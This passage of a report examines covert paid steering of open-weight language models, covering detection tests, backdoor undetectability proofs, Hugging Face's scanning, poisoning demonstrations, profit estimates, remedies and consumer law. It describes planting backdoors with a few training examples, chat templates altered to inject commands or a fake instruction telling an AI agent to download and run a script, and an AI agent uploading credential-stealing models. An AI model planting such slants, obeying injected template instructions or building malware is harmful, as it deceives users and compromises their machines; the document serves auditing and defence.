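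They did find one possible warning sign. Models with planted sentiment scored up to 10 points differently on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, while their scores on three other benchmarks barely differed. But they compared these models with clean fine-tunes made on the same data, which an auditor in that position would not have.

### What cryptography rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no test can find every backdoor in certain classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories).

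"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor from black-box testing. A signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Testers have no practical way to find an input that reveals the backdoor, because they would have to forge a signature. The proof covers any model but assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that testers see only inputs and outputs.

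For some methods of training on randomly chosen features, a malicious developer can tamper with the random numbers to leave a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even a white-box test with access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for networks whose first layer compresses the input using random weights.

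Language models don't fit these conditions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks, but the original proofs don't apply to them because training shapes the weights in ways nobody can fully describe, so the undetectability of backdoors in these networks is a conjecture.

The proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that poisoned training data can't achieve the same result. The model has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples, so poisoning can't plant a trigger that is too hard to learn. A defender with the weights and enough labelled examples can reconstruct a learnable trigger. This helps less in practice, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no labelled examples of it.

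Advertisers can't rely on customers to activate a cryptographic trigger, because customers ask ordinary questions and don't type digital signatures. A tester can ask the same questions, so the difficulty is collecting enough answers to detect the steering, not discovering a secret trigger. The exception is a sponsor who controls part of the input, such as a web page that the assistant reads, and can put the signature there.

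### Whether open weights favour the defender

Open weights can help defenders detect tampering, as is often argued, because anyone can compare a fine-tune with its original. The evidence supports this when an honest original is available and the fine-tuning was narrow. The clearest sign is the gap between 91% and 39% in the experiments by Minder and colleagues. The disappointing results of white-box tools in AuditBench don't contradict this, because those tools examined the suspect model without comparing it with its original.

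Outsiders can't make this comparison on a model that a company offers only through its own website. With a downloaded model, one capable researcher can find a problem and publish a test that everyone else can repeat on the same file.

But the comparison can't reveal a preference that both models share, and many uploads don't name a parent. An approximate parent may be enough, since Minder and colleagues also got good results by comparing fine-tuned assistants with the base models from before assistant training. They tested this with only five planted falsehoods in two types of model, though, and those falsehoods left strong traces to begin with.

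Openness also helps attackers, who can download every published scanner, run it in private and adjust a slanted model until it passes. Khilar's experiments show that this can be done without making the attack less effective. Even if the full-precision file passes, a quantised copy may still be slanted, as with the models that promoted McDonald's only after compression.

Even developers who have the training data can't rely on checking it alone. Draganov and colleagues found that some poisoned data passes screening, though audits of the finished model sometimes detect the result.

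Open weights therefore give defenders an advantage, but only if someone runs the comparison, and Banerjee and Aarne describe model auditing in general as underdeveloped. The protection is strongest against careless tampering, such as a hobbyist's fine-tune with an obvious slant, and weakest against a sponsor who has prepared for inspection.

### What a small shop could run

The kitchen shop from earlier has one quantised file, a model card and perhaps one employee who can write a short program. It can't rule out every slant, but it has an advantage over a general auditor because it cares about only a few products.

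A shop that sells 12 types of product and stocks five brands of each has 60 possible preferences to test. With a Bonferroni correction, detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in how often a model recommends a brand takes about 300 answers per product type from each of the two models being compared, or 7,200 in total. At five seconds per answer, an ordinary computer would finish in about ten hours. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take more than three days. The shop should test with the exact file, template, settings and system prompt that its customers will get, since any of them could cause a slant.

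The employee also needs a reference model. The best choice is the original Alder, quantised with the same software and given the same system prompt. Its template should come from Alder's developer, in case someone has altered the one supplied with the hobbyist's model. Any gap between the two models may have an innocent explanation, such as a cooking dataset full of praise for one good pan. A large gap is a reason to read the answers and ask the hobbyist about the data, but it doesn't prove that anyone was paid.

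Even if the shop can't identify the original, it can test for a brand preference by swapping brand names between otherwise identical product descriptions and checking whether the model keeps choosing the same name. Untampered models often prefer famous brands, so a strong preference for an obscure one would be more suspicious.

Comparing token probabilities, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did, is another check that takes fairly little computation. It runs only the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts through both models and produces one list of words that the fine-tune has become more likely to use. The employee can look for brand names in that list without having a suspect in advance. The check would catch many careless sponsors, but not one who trained the model to behave normally on such texts.

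Rare triggers are easier to catch after launch, because the shop's customers will ask questions that no tester would think of, and their conversations will contain whatever triggers a seller expected them to supply. If the shop lawfully keeps records, counting the brands recommended each week takes almost no effort. A brand that does unusually well among customers who mention a certain supermarket would be worth investigating, although a pattern found by searching records needs a fresh test to confirm it.

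If the ten-hour test finds nothing, the shop has fairly good evidence that its assistant doesn't favour any of the 60 brands by 15 points or more on the kinds of questions it asked, though the test would miss about one in five such slants.

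## Model hubs: what they check and what they reward

A model hub could run a test similar to the kitchen shop's ten-hour one before anyone downloads Alder-Kitchen, so that every firm wouldn't have to repeat it. Hugging Face, the largest hub, mainly checks uploads for malicious software, and its security documentation describes no test of what a model recommends. People who download models judge what the hub doesn't check largely by the uploader's name and the model's popularity.

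### Hugging Face and its prospective owner

The chipmaker Nvidia says more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Fortune (2026), citing a securities filing, reports that the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

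Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer, and that users can choose their own software, cloud provider and chips. The promises don't cover how the site ranks models in search results or trending lists. The ranking matters because Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models. A hub that listed its owner's models first would influence which ones people download without altering any of them. This report would not count that as covert steering, because the preference would be in the website and not in a model, but it could serve the same commercial purpose. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* identifies steering developers towards Nvidia's products as something to watch for.

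Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. That implies revenue of about $150 million a year, or roughly $50 per model on the site, which leaves little money for examining each one closely.

### What happens to an upload

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. If it finds an unsafe file, it warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. A file with no result beside it may be waiting to be scanned, or the scan may have failed.

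A second check concerns pickle, a file format that many developers use for weights. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out as it loads the model, so opening one can be dangerous. Hugging Face lists the outside code that each pickle file calls on, and has developed a safer format called safetensors. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* also suggests loading models only from people and organisations you trust, but a newcomer to the site has little basis for deciding whom to trust. A third check looks for passwords and access keys that uploaders have left in their files by mistake.

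Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, scan the models too. Protect AI's tool catches exploits in pickle and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes later additions to the tool, including a check for "archive slip", a trick in which a compressed file writes to parts of a computer it should not reach. The Next Web (2026) reported that by May 2026 Protect AI had found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

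JFrog's scanner detects malicious program code inside model files. Hugging Face's documentation describes it as detecting "malicious behavior in machine learning models", which could mislead a hurried reader. A set of weights can favour Ostrel headphones without containing any such code, so it could be in the safest format and pass every scan.

### Rules on deception and promotion

Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, bans "intentionally deceptive" content. A hobbyist who secretly took money from Ostrel would probably break this rule. But the policy's examples are disinformation, phishing, scams and inauthentic behaviour, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that gives slanted shopping advice months after its upload.

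The policy also treats advertising products or services as a form of spam, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. This rule could discourage honesty about sponsorship, because a hobbyist who wrote "sponsored by Ostrel" on the model card would look more like an advertiser than one who took the money and wrote nothing.

Enforcement seems uneven even when an uploader states a model's purpose openly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose makers had removed the safety training. In early October, Hugging Face took down one whose name included "for offensive cyber", but left up several others that advertised similar abilities, including some by the same person. The company did not explain the difference. Moderators can find such models by searching their names and descriptions,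 but someone selling covert recommendations would have no reason to mention them there.

### Popularity as a sign of safety

With millions of models to choose from, people rely on download counts, likes and trending lists, all of which can mislead. In a case from May 2026, someone uploaded a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model with a program that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. The uploader had copied the real model card almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

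A fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports that someone is suspected of inflating these numbers to make the model look trustworthy. Hugging Face's policy forbids offering rewards for likes, but its trending list promoted the fake before the company removed it.

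Investigators linked six more uploads to the same software. Several had names such as "Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF", in the style volunteers use for quantised copies of well-known models. Such names are a good disguise because people are used to getting these files from strangers. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced count models, not downloads, so they can't show what share of people get a third party's version.

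Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. One person may download it several times, and automated systems may download it again whenever they restart. The count is also for the model's page, not for a particular version of the file, so a fine-tuner could build a good reputation with an unbiased model, then replace it with a slanted one and keep the reputation.

The people who make popular versions may have good reason to accept a sponsor's money. They can host a public model for free, but they aren't paid for downloads. Someone whose quantised files have been downloaded a hundred thousand times may have earned only thanks, and perhaps a better chance of a job. An offer of a few thousand dollars to add some "product knowledge" to the next version could be tempting, and might not sound dishonest.

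The hub has different incentives, but they don't favour close inspection either. More models attract more users, some of whom pay for extra services. A slow or strict review would cost money and could send uploaders elsewhere, while most of its benefits would go to shoppers who have never heard of the hub. Nvidia also gains from having more models. An investor quoted by Axios argues that more competition would make models cheaper and leave more of the profit for Nvidia, which sells the chips.

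### Demonstrations of planted behaviour

In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security showed that a hub's users could receive an altered model without any obvious warning. It edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to set foot on the Moon. The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in EleutherAI.

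PoisonGPT had nothing to do with advertising, and changing one fact is easier than creating a preference that affects answers to many questions. Mithril was also developing a product for certifying where models come from, so it had an interest in showing that people needed one. But the demonstration combined a targeted change with a trusted name, and a covert advertiser would want both.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). SecurityLab's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) describes the steps. She first trained the model to write code in a different style, which it kept even when told to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a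 security hole that would let an attacker run commands. The model also did this in subjects the examples had not covered. Larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones.

This was a code backdoor, not an advertisement, but promoting a brand would probably take similar effort. The experiment that trained a model to suggest NordVPN also used ten altered examples, although they were part of a larger dataset.

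Others have reported similar results using similar resources. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes training a model to include a chosen web address in the code it wrote, which took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes training an adapter for each of five open-weight models. The altered models behaved normally on every other task tested, but inserted a potentially malicious change every time someone asked them to edit the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Limiting a brand preference to one kind of product would take the same sort of training.

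### What people have found on the site

In real attacks on Hugging Face's users, the attackers have usually aimed to run malicious software. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises an investigation by Pluto Security into 31 uploads that posed as small versions of the Qwen2 model. The most popular upload contained no model and installed a program that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. Hugging Face's scanners missed it because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the harm came from ordinary-looking Python code.

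That upload had 28,412 downloads by 28 October 2026. After complaints, Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, and within days the attacker published 19 more fakes. The main cryptocurrency wallet received about $5,000, or about 16 cents for each of the campaign's roughly 32,000 downloads.

Attackers can also automate the work. In November 2026, JFrog found an AI agent uploading fake models that stole passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent tested its first upload on its own computer and accidentally published its own secrets. Hugging Face showed no warning for its second attempt, which contained no weights. The site disabled all 13 of the agent's uploads the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

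Another discovery from the same week is much closer to covert steering because it involved working language models that gave altered answers. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model pages on the site that found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two of these, uploaded by someone using the name Mir2k, each had a program for taking control of a Windows computer hidden at the end of the file, after the weights, in a part that model-loading software does not read.

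The hidden program did nothing by itself. Days later, Mir2k changed the chat templates so that each model began its answers with a command for the user to run, which would unpack the program and start it. Anyone who had read the templates on the first day would have found nothing wrong. The other three models came from a second uploader. When the user typed a certain phrase, their template added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

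Düzgün's scan found people using the kind of template attack on a public hub that Fogel and colleagues had shown in the laboratory. The same technique could just as easily promote Ostrel headphones. Hugging Face had blocked the five models by 29 November, according to Dobler's *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026).

None of these is a confirmed case of paid product placement in shared weights. The nearest is still Guo and colleagues' claim about models altered to promote gambling websites, but they identified neither a model nor a seller. The investigators who found the cases above were looking for malware, so the figure of five malicious models in more than three million is reassuring about hidden programs of this kind but gives a shop almost no information about slanted recommendations.

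### A rough estimate for one steered copy

The estimate below shows when slanting a popular fine-tune might be profitable. All the figures except the computing cost are illustrative assumptions.

Suppose Ostrel pays a fine-tuner $5,000 to slant the next version of a popular model. Computing costs another $100, the upper limit of what Paxton-Fear spent. As in the earlier sales example, steering raises the share of answers that recommend Ostrel by 15 percentage points, and a recommendation raises the chance of a purchase by 40 points. Each question about headphones therefore produces an average of 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 extra sales. Ostrel makes $20 on each pair.

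| | Home users only | One large retailer |
|---|---|---|
| How people use the model | 30,000 downloads, of which 5% lead to regular use | The retailer builds its shopping assistant on it |
| Headphone questions in a year | 1,500 (one per regular user) | 50,000 |
| Extra sales | 90 | 3,000 |
| Extra profit before costs | $1,800 | $60,000 |
| Result after paying $5,100 | Loss of $3,300 | Gain of $54,900 |

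Downloads matter much less here than who is downloading. Thirty thousand hobbyists might ask very few questions about headphones, but a single retailer could bring in thousands of customers who are ready to buy. Ostrel can't know in advance whether a retailer will pick up the model. If p is the chance that one does, and the home users' purchases happen either way, Ostrel breaks even when:

1,800 + 60,000p = 5,100

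This gives p = 0.055, or about one chance in 18. If a recommendation raises the chance of a purchase by only 20 percentage points, the profits halve and p has to be 0.14, or one in seven. Most fine-tunes on the site probably have a much smaller chance than that of being used in a large retailer's assistant, since a large retailer can afford to get its model directly from a known developer. A small kitchen shop is a more likely user but brings in fewer sales.

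A sponsor could improve its odds by slanting many models at once. The same training examples would work for all of them, and an AI agent could do much of the uploading. Slanting a popular dataset might be even cheaper, because other people would then train and distribute the models without charging Ostrel anything. But every extra copy gives someone another chance to notice the slant.

The result also depends on profit per sale. At a profit of $20 per sale, the home users in the table are worth 6 cents per download, less than the cryptocurrency attacker earned. A company selling investments or online gambling might make hundreds of dollars from one new customer, and at $200 per sale the home users alone would bring in $18,000.

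### Why paid placement may be rare

A company that wants chatbots to mention its products has easier options than altering weights. It can buy a labelled advertisement, pay a retailer to write a favourable system prompt, or plant a few words on a forum, which worked on research agents in simulation. These methods reach users of the largest commercial chatbots, while a slanted open-weight model reaches only people who use it or something derived from it.

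A preference in the weights is also a poor advertising product. The sponsor can't see the conversations, choose the audience or stop the campaign. If Ostrel discontinues its headphones next spring, downloaded copies will keep recommending them. The sponsor would also struggle to tell whether the money was well spent, because there are no clicks to count. The model could give customers a discount code, but a code that appeared only in one model's answers would be strong evidence of who had paid.

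The sponsor also risks its reputation. Other people keep copies of an open-weight model, so the sponsor can't destroy the evidence. The fine-tuner also knows about the deal, and could publish the messages or ask for more money. A well-known headphone maker would risk a scandal for what might be a few thousand dollars in profit.

These reasons are less persuasive for sellers with no reputation to protect, such as illegal gambling sites, and for affiliate marketers, who earn a commission on sales of other companies' products. An affiliate could slant a model towards a company's brand without telling the company, which might then be accused of paying for something it knew nothing about.

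### Why it may go unseen

Victims of malware have some chance of noticing it. A cryptocurrency miner slows the computer and uses electricity, and antivirus software may recognise a program that steals passwords. But a shopper who follows a slanted recommendation still gets working headphones and has no reason to complain.

Nobody is clearly responsible for funding the tests that would reveal a small slant. Even a tester who found one might report it as ordinary brand bias, because the model's answers alone wouldn't show that anyone had paid for it.

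For these reasons, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that paid placement doesn't happen. The commercial arguments against it are somewhat stronger evidence that established brands seldom try it, but they are weaker evidence for gambling and other businesses where each new customer is worth a lot of money.

### What each remedy would prove

Proposals for making shared models more trustworthy often combine several kinds of evidence, most of which concern where a model came from rather than how it behaves.

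| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key published this exact file | Whether the file is slanted |
| Lineage record or bill of materials | What the uploader says went into the model | Whether the list is true and complete, and what the model learned |
| Derivation test | Two models' weights probably have a common origin | What changed between them, and why |
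| Proof of training | A stated dataset and procedure produced these weights | Whether the dataset was slanted |
| Behavioural test | How the model answered the test questions | How it answers other questions, and whether anyone intended a slant |

Signatures are best at stopping impersonation. Mithril could not have signed its model with EleutherAI's key, and the person who faked Privacy Filter could not have used OpenAI's. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that hubs enforce signing. Signing would also help if someone broke into the hub, as OpenAI's models did earlier in 2026, because replacing a file would invalidate its signature. But people would have to check the signature and know whose key to expect. Signatures also don't protect against a fine-tuner who takes a sponsor's money, because the fine-tuner can legitimately sign the slanted model. The Mir2k uploader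 could have signed the altered templates too.

A lineage record names a model's parents, and a bill of materials lists its components more fully, including datasets and software. If investigators discover that a cooking dataset was slanted, they can use these records to find every model trained on it, though a dishonest uploader could leave the dataset out. The hobbyist who made Alder-Kitchen could also list the stranger's dataset accurately without knowing that it was slanted. Even a full list of components wouldn't reveal a preference that the model had learned from them. Trend Micro considers traditional detection methods largely ineffective against planted behaviour for a similar reason.

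Derivation tests can catch some false or missing entries. A tool such as modelDNA compares weights to identify a model's relatives, so an uploader could not easily pass off an altered Alder as a model built from scratch. For detecting steering, the greatest benefit of these tests may be helping testers find the right reference model when the model card names no parent. The tests don't work for distilled students.

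Proofs of training are a more ambitious check. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples the model saw in between. A checker then picks some intervals, repeats the training and compares the results. Rerunning 10 intervals out of 1,000 takes about 1% of the computation used in the original training. But if the developer secretly used slanted examples in just one interval, the checker has a 1% chance of picking it. Since repeated training rarely gives exactly the same weights, the checker has to accept a near match, and a small slant might fit within that allowance. The checker also needs the training data, which most developers keep private.

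Even a perfect proof of how a model was trained would not show that the data was fair. An accurate record of the Gibble teacher's training, for example, would include all 25 examples that promoted the invented shop.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably detect tampering by inspecting a model, and calls for independent auditors and provenance standards. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees that provenance and independent checks are needed but objects to Semgrep's emphasis on inspection. It treats the problem as one of integrity, to be solved with verified lineage, reproducible training and tamper-evident files. These measures would work well against a stranger who alters a trusted developer's model during distribution. They would help less against covert steering by the developer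 or fine-tuner, because the file would be exactly what its maker intended.

### Testing models at upload

Only behavioural testing measures the slant itself. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents Microsoft's search for hidden triggers as groundwork for a scanner that could check models in bulk. That scanner works mainly on fixed trigger phrases, so a hub looking for product preferences would also have to ask models many questions about products.

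The cost depends on how many models the hub tests. Looking for a 5-point slant across 1,000 product categories takes about 3.3 million answers from the suspect model, according to the earlier calculation, if the hub reuses each parent model's answers for all its descendants. Assume that an answer is 400 tokens long and that a small model produces a million tokens for 10 cents:

3,300,000 × 400 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.10 = $132

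Testing 3 million models this way would cost about $400 million, more than twice Hugging Face's annual revenue. The actual cost would be lower, because many of the models on the site handle images or sound and don't recommend products, but testing everything would still be unrealistic. Testing the 10,000 most popular language models would cost about $1.3 million, less than 1% of revenue, plus the cost of staff to interpret the results and handle complaints.

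Concentrating on popular models makes sense for this problem, since a slanted model that nobody downloads does no harm. The hub would need to repeat the test whenever an uploader changed the weights or template. Otherwise, an uploader like Mir2k could pass with an unslanted file and alter it the following week. The hub should also test quantised files separately and keep some of its questions secret so that a sponsor can't train a model to pass. The test could still miss a model that is slanted only in response to a narrow trigger.

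A hub could also take two cheaper measures that don't require testing models. It could show downloads and likes separately for each version of a file, so that a new version wouldn't carry over the counts of an old one. It could also require uploaders to state whether anyone paid them, gave them computing credits or asked them to favour a product, and make clear that an honest answer won't count as spam. Some uploaders would lie, but a written denial would be easier to use against them than an empty model card.

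## When undisclosed steering breaks consumer law

Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom already forbids businesses to present paid recommendations as impartial. These laws don't mention model weights, and no court or regulator in the three jurisdictions appears to have ruled on a preference trained into them. But officials have applied the same principle to newspaper columns, television programmes, search engines and influencers, and a chatbot that secretly promotes a sponsor is similar. Deciding who is responsible and proving that anyone paid are harder problems.

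Suppose Ostrel, the invented headphone brand, pays a fine-tuner $5,000 to make a model recommend its headphones. The fine-tuner uploads the model to a hub and describes it on its model card as a general shopping assistant, without mentioning the payment. A small electronics shop, unaware of the deal, builds its own assistant on the model, and a customer buys Ostrel headphones on the assistant's advice.

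### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has used the same three-part test for deception since the 1980s:

- Someone makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
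- It is material, meaning that it would probably affect what those consumers choose or do.

The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive.

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) applies this test to native advertising, adverts that look like the articles or search results around them. Consumers expect a search engine to rank results by impartial criteria, so the FTC considers it deceptive to sell a higher position without clearly disclosing it. An advert that disguises its source is deceptive even if all its claims about the product are true. This matters for chatbots because the ones in the bookshop experiment made very few false statements when promoting sponsored titles.

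Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), people and organisations that recommend products must disclose any "material connection" to the seller, meaning a link that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the recommendation. Payment counts, and so do free products, even if the seller asks for nothing in return. This requirement is broader than the definition of covert steering, since a hobbyist who accepted unconditional computing credits from a cloud company and then recommended its services might still have to disclose them.

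One example in the Guides closely resembles Ostrel's case. A website ranks wireless headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher positions. The FTC regards the rankings as deceptive whether or not the site claims to be independent. Disclosure would not be enough, because the payments determine the order. The site's operator is liable, and a manufacturer that paid may be liable too. By the same reasoning, the fine-tuner could not fix this by writing "sponsored by Ostrel" on the model card. The card would also fail as a disclosure because shoppers never see it, and the Guides require online disclosures to be unavoidable.

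It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer is an endorsement. The Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views of someone other than the advertiser. That party must be, or appear to be, "an individual, group, or institution". Shoppers might take the assistant's answer as the shop's opinion, which would make the shop the endorser. Or a court might decide that shoppers see the answer as only a program's output and don't attribute it to anyone. The FTC could still use the general deception test, which doesn't require an endorser. It could also use that test if the model disparaged Ostrel's competitors, since the Guides treat paid criticism as potentially deceptive but not as an endorsement.

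Neither document is a statute, so the FTC would still have to prove a breach of section 5. A company that breaks section 5 for the first time usually faces an order to stop, not a fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers. Individuals can't sue under section 5, but many states have similar laws that let them.

### What the FTC now proposes for AI

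Most of the FTC's earlier AI cases concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's advertising of a "robot lawyer". The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, deals with hidden aims. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies advertise their systems as trying to give the best possible answer, and that customers believe them. A company that secretly trains its system to put something else first may therefore be deceiving its customers. The proposal does not cover errors that result from technical limits, such as hallucinations.

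The FTC's (2026) announcement of the proposal mentioned only "undisclosed ideological objectives", but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes the proposal as covering "ideological or other objectives". Paid promotion would be easier to challenge than ideology, because the FTC has treated hidden sponsorship as deceptive for decades.

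The proposal has weaknesses that a defendant in a commercial case could also use. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, accepts that motive is irrelevant to deception but objects that the FTC has assumed what consumers expect. The FTC infers an industry-wide promise from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which Sayyed considers puffery, a vague boast that nobody takes literally. The FTC also cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check AI answers, which may show that people rely on the answers but doesn't show what they believe about how the developer trained the model.

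Sayyed would have the FTC prove the expectation for each company and each claim, using surveys or consumer testimony. For Ostrel, the FTC would have to show that customers expect a shop's assistant to be impartial. Customers might instead assume that any shop promotes whatever earns it the most. But an assistant that asks about a customer's needs and then names the "best match" suggests that it chose the headphones to suit the customer. A survey could help settle this, though the answer might be different for a general chatbot.

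The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, lists the statement as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law. The FTC has also been wary of pursuing companies for what others do with their tools. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate fake reviews. Ostrel's fine-tuner is in a weaker position than Rytr, having taken money to build the deception into the product.

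### The European Union's rules on hidden promotion

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has been law since 2005 and covers businesses' dealings with consumers. Three of its provisions could apply to a steered shopping assistant.

| Provision | What it prohibits | Must the practice be likely to affect a purchase? | Main doubt in Ostrel's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commercial intent (Article 7) | Failing to make a commercial purpose clear when the context doesn't | Yes | Customers already know that a shop wants to sell them things |
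| Paid editorial content (Annex I, point 11) | Promoting a product through editorial content in the media without making clear that a trader paid for it | No | A chatbot's answer may not be editorial content |
| Paid ranking (Annex I, point 11a) | Providing search results without disclosing payments for a higher position | No | The shop received no payment |

The practices in Annex I are illegal in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to argue about their effect on customers. In a 2021 case about the fashion retailer Peek & Cloppenburg, the EU's Court of Justice held that anything with monetary value can count as payment, including free use of photographs. Free computing credits would probably qualify if they were clearly linked to the promotion.

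The ban on undisclosed paid ranking seems the best match, because the directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology produces it. A chatbot that names Ostrel first gives it prominence. But legislators were thinking of a seller paying the company that runs the search. Here the fine-tuner was paid, and the shop provides the results. A narrow reading would exclude the shop, which can't disclose a payment it doesn't know about, but the ban doesn't specify who must be paid, so a broad reading would include it. No court appears to have decided which reading is correct.

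The Digital Services Act is less useful here. It requires online platforms to label advertisements and identify who paid for them, but it defines an advertisement as something a platform displays in return for payment, and nobody paid the hub. The shop is not an online platform under the act, because its assistant doesn't publish material from users. However, platforms above a certain size must let users declare that their uploads contain commercial communications. If that duty extends to models, the hub may already have to offer something like a sponsorship declaration, but it is unsettled whether weights can "contain" a commercial communication.

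### The AI Act's harm threshold

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only if all of these conditions are met:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
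- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Hidden promotion might satisfy the first three conditions. The fourth would usually exclude the headphones example, since a customer who pays $20 too much has not suffered significant harm. A model that steered people with gambling problems towards a betting site would be a much stronger case. The harms described in the act's recitals, which explain its purpose, include serious damage to someone's finances and harm that builds up over time.

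The act also refers to harm to a "group of persons". A regulator could argue that a million customers who each lose $20 have together suffered significant harm. A defendant would reply that this makes the threshold meaningless, because almost any misleading advert costs the public something in total. The recitals give the defendant some support, since they state that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, but covert steering may not be lawful advertising.

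Open weights complicate this further because the ban applies to AI systems, and the act treats a model as only one component of a system. The shop connected the model to a website and a catalogue, so it looks more like the supplier of the prohibited system than the fine-tuner does, even though it knows less.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would address manipulative website design and influencer marketing, among other things. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties as of December 2026.

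### The British version

The consumer chapters of the United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect in April 2025, replacing similarly worded regulations based on the EU directive. The act bans paid editorial content that isn't clearly identified as paid, and it treats hiding a commercial purpose as a misleading omission if this would probably change an average consumer's decision. Its list of 32 banned practices has no separate entry for paid search rankings, so a British regulator would have to rely on the rules about misleading conduct and show a likely effect on purchases.

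The British act also makes clear that a trader's commercial practices include promoting another trader's product, which helps against a fine-tuner who sells no headphones. The Competition and Markets Authority can find that a business has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. For a large brand, that is a more serious threat than a first order under section 5.

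### Brand, fine-tuner, hub and shop

The table covers the same four questions for everyone in Ostrel's case. Whether someone is a trader matters mainly in Europe, because section 5 covers both individuals and companies whose conduct affects commerce.

| | Is it a trader? | Did it make the representation? | Does it need to have known? | What exemption might it claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrel | Yes | Through others, whom it paid | No, but it did | None that clearly fits |
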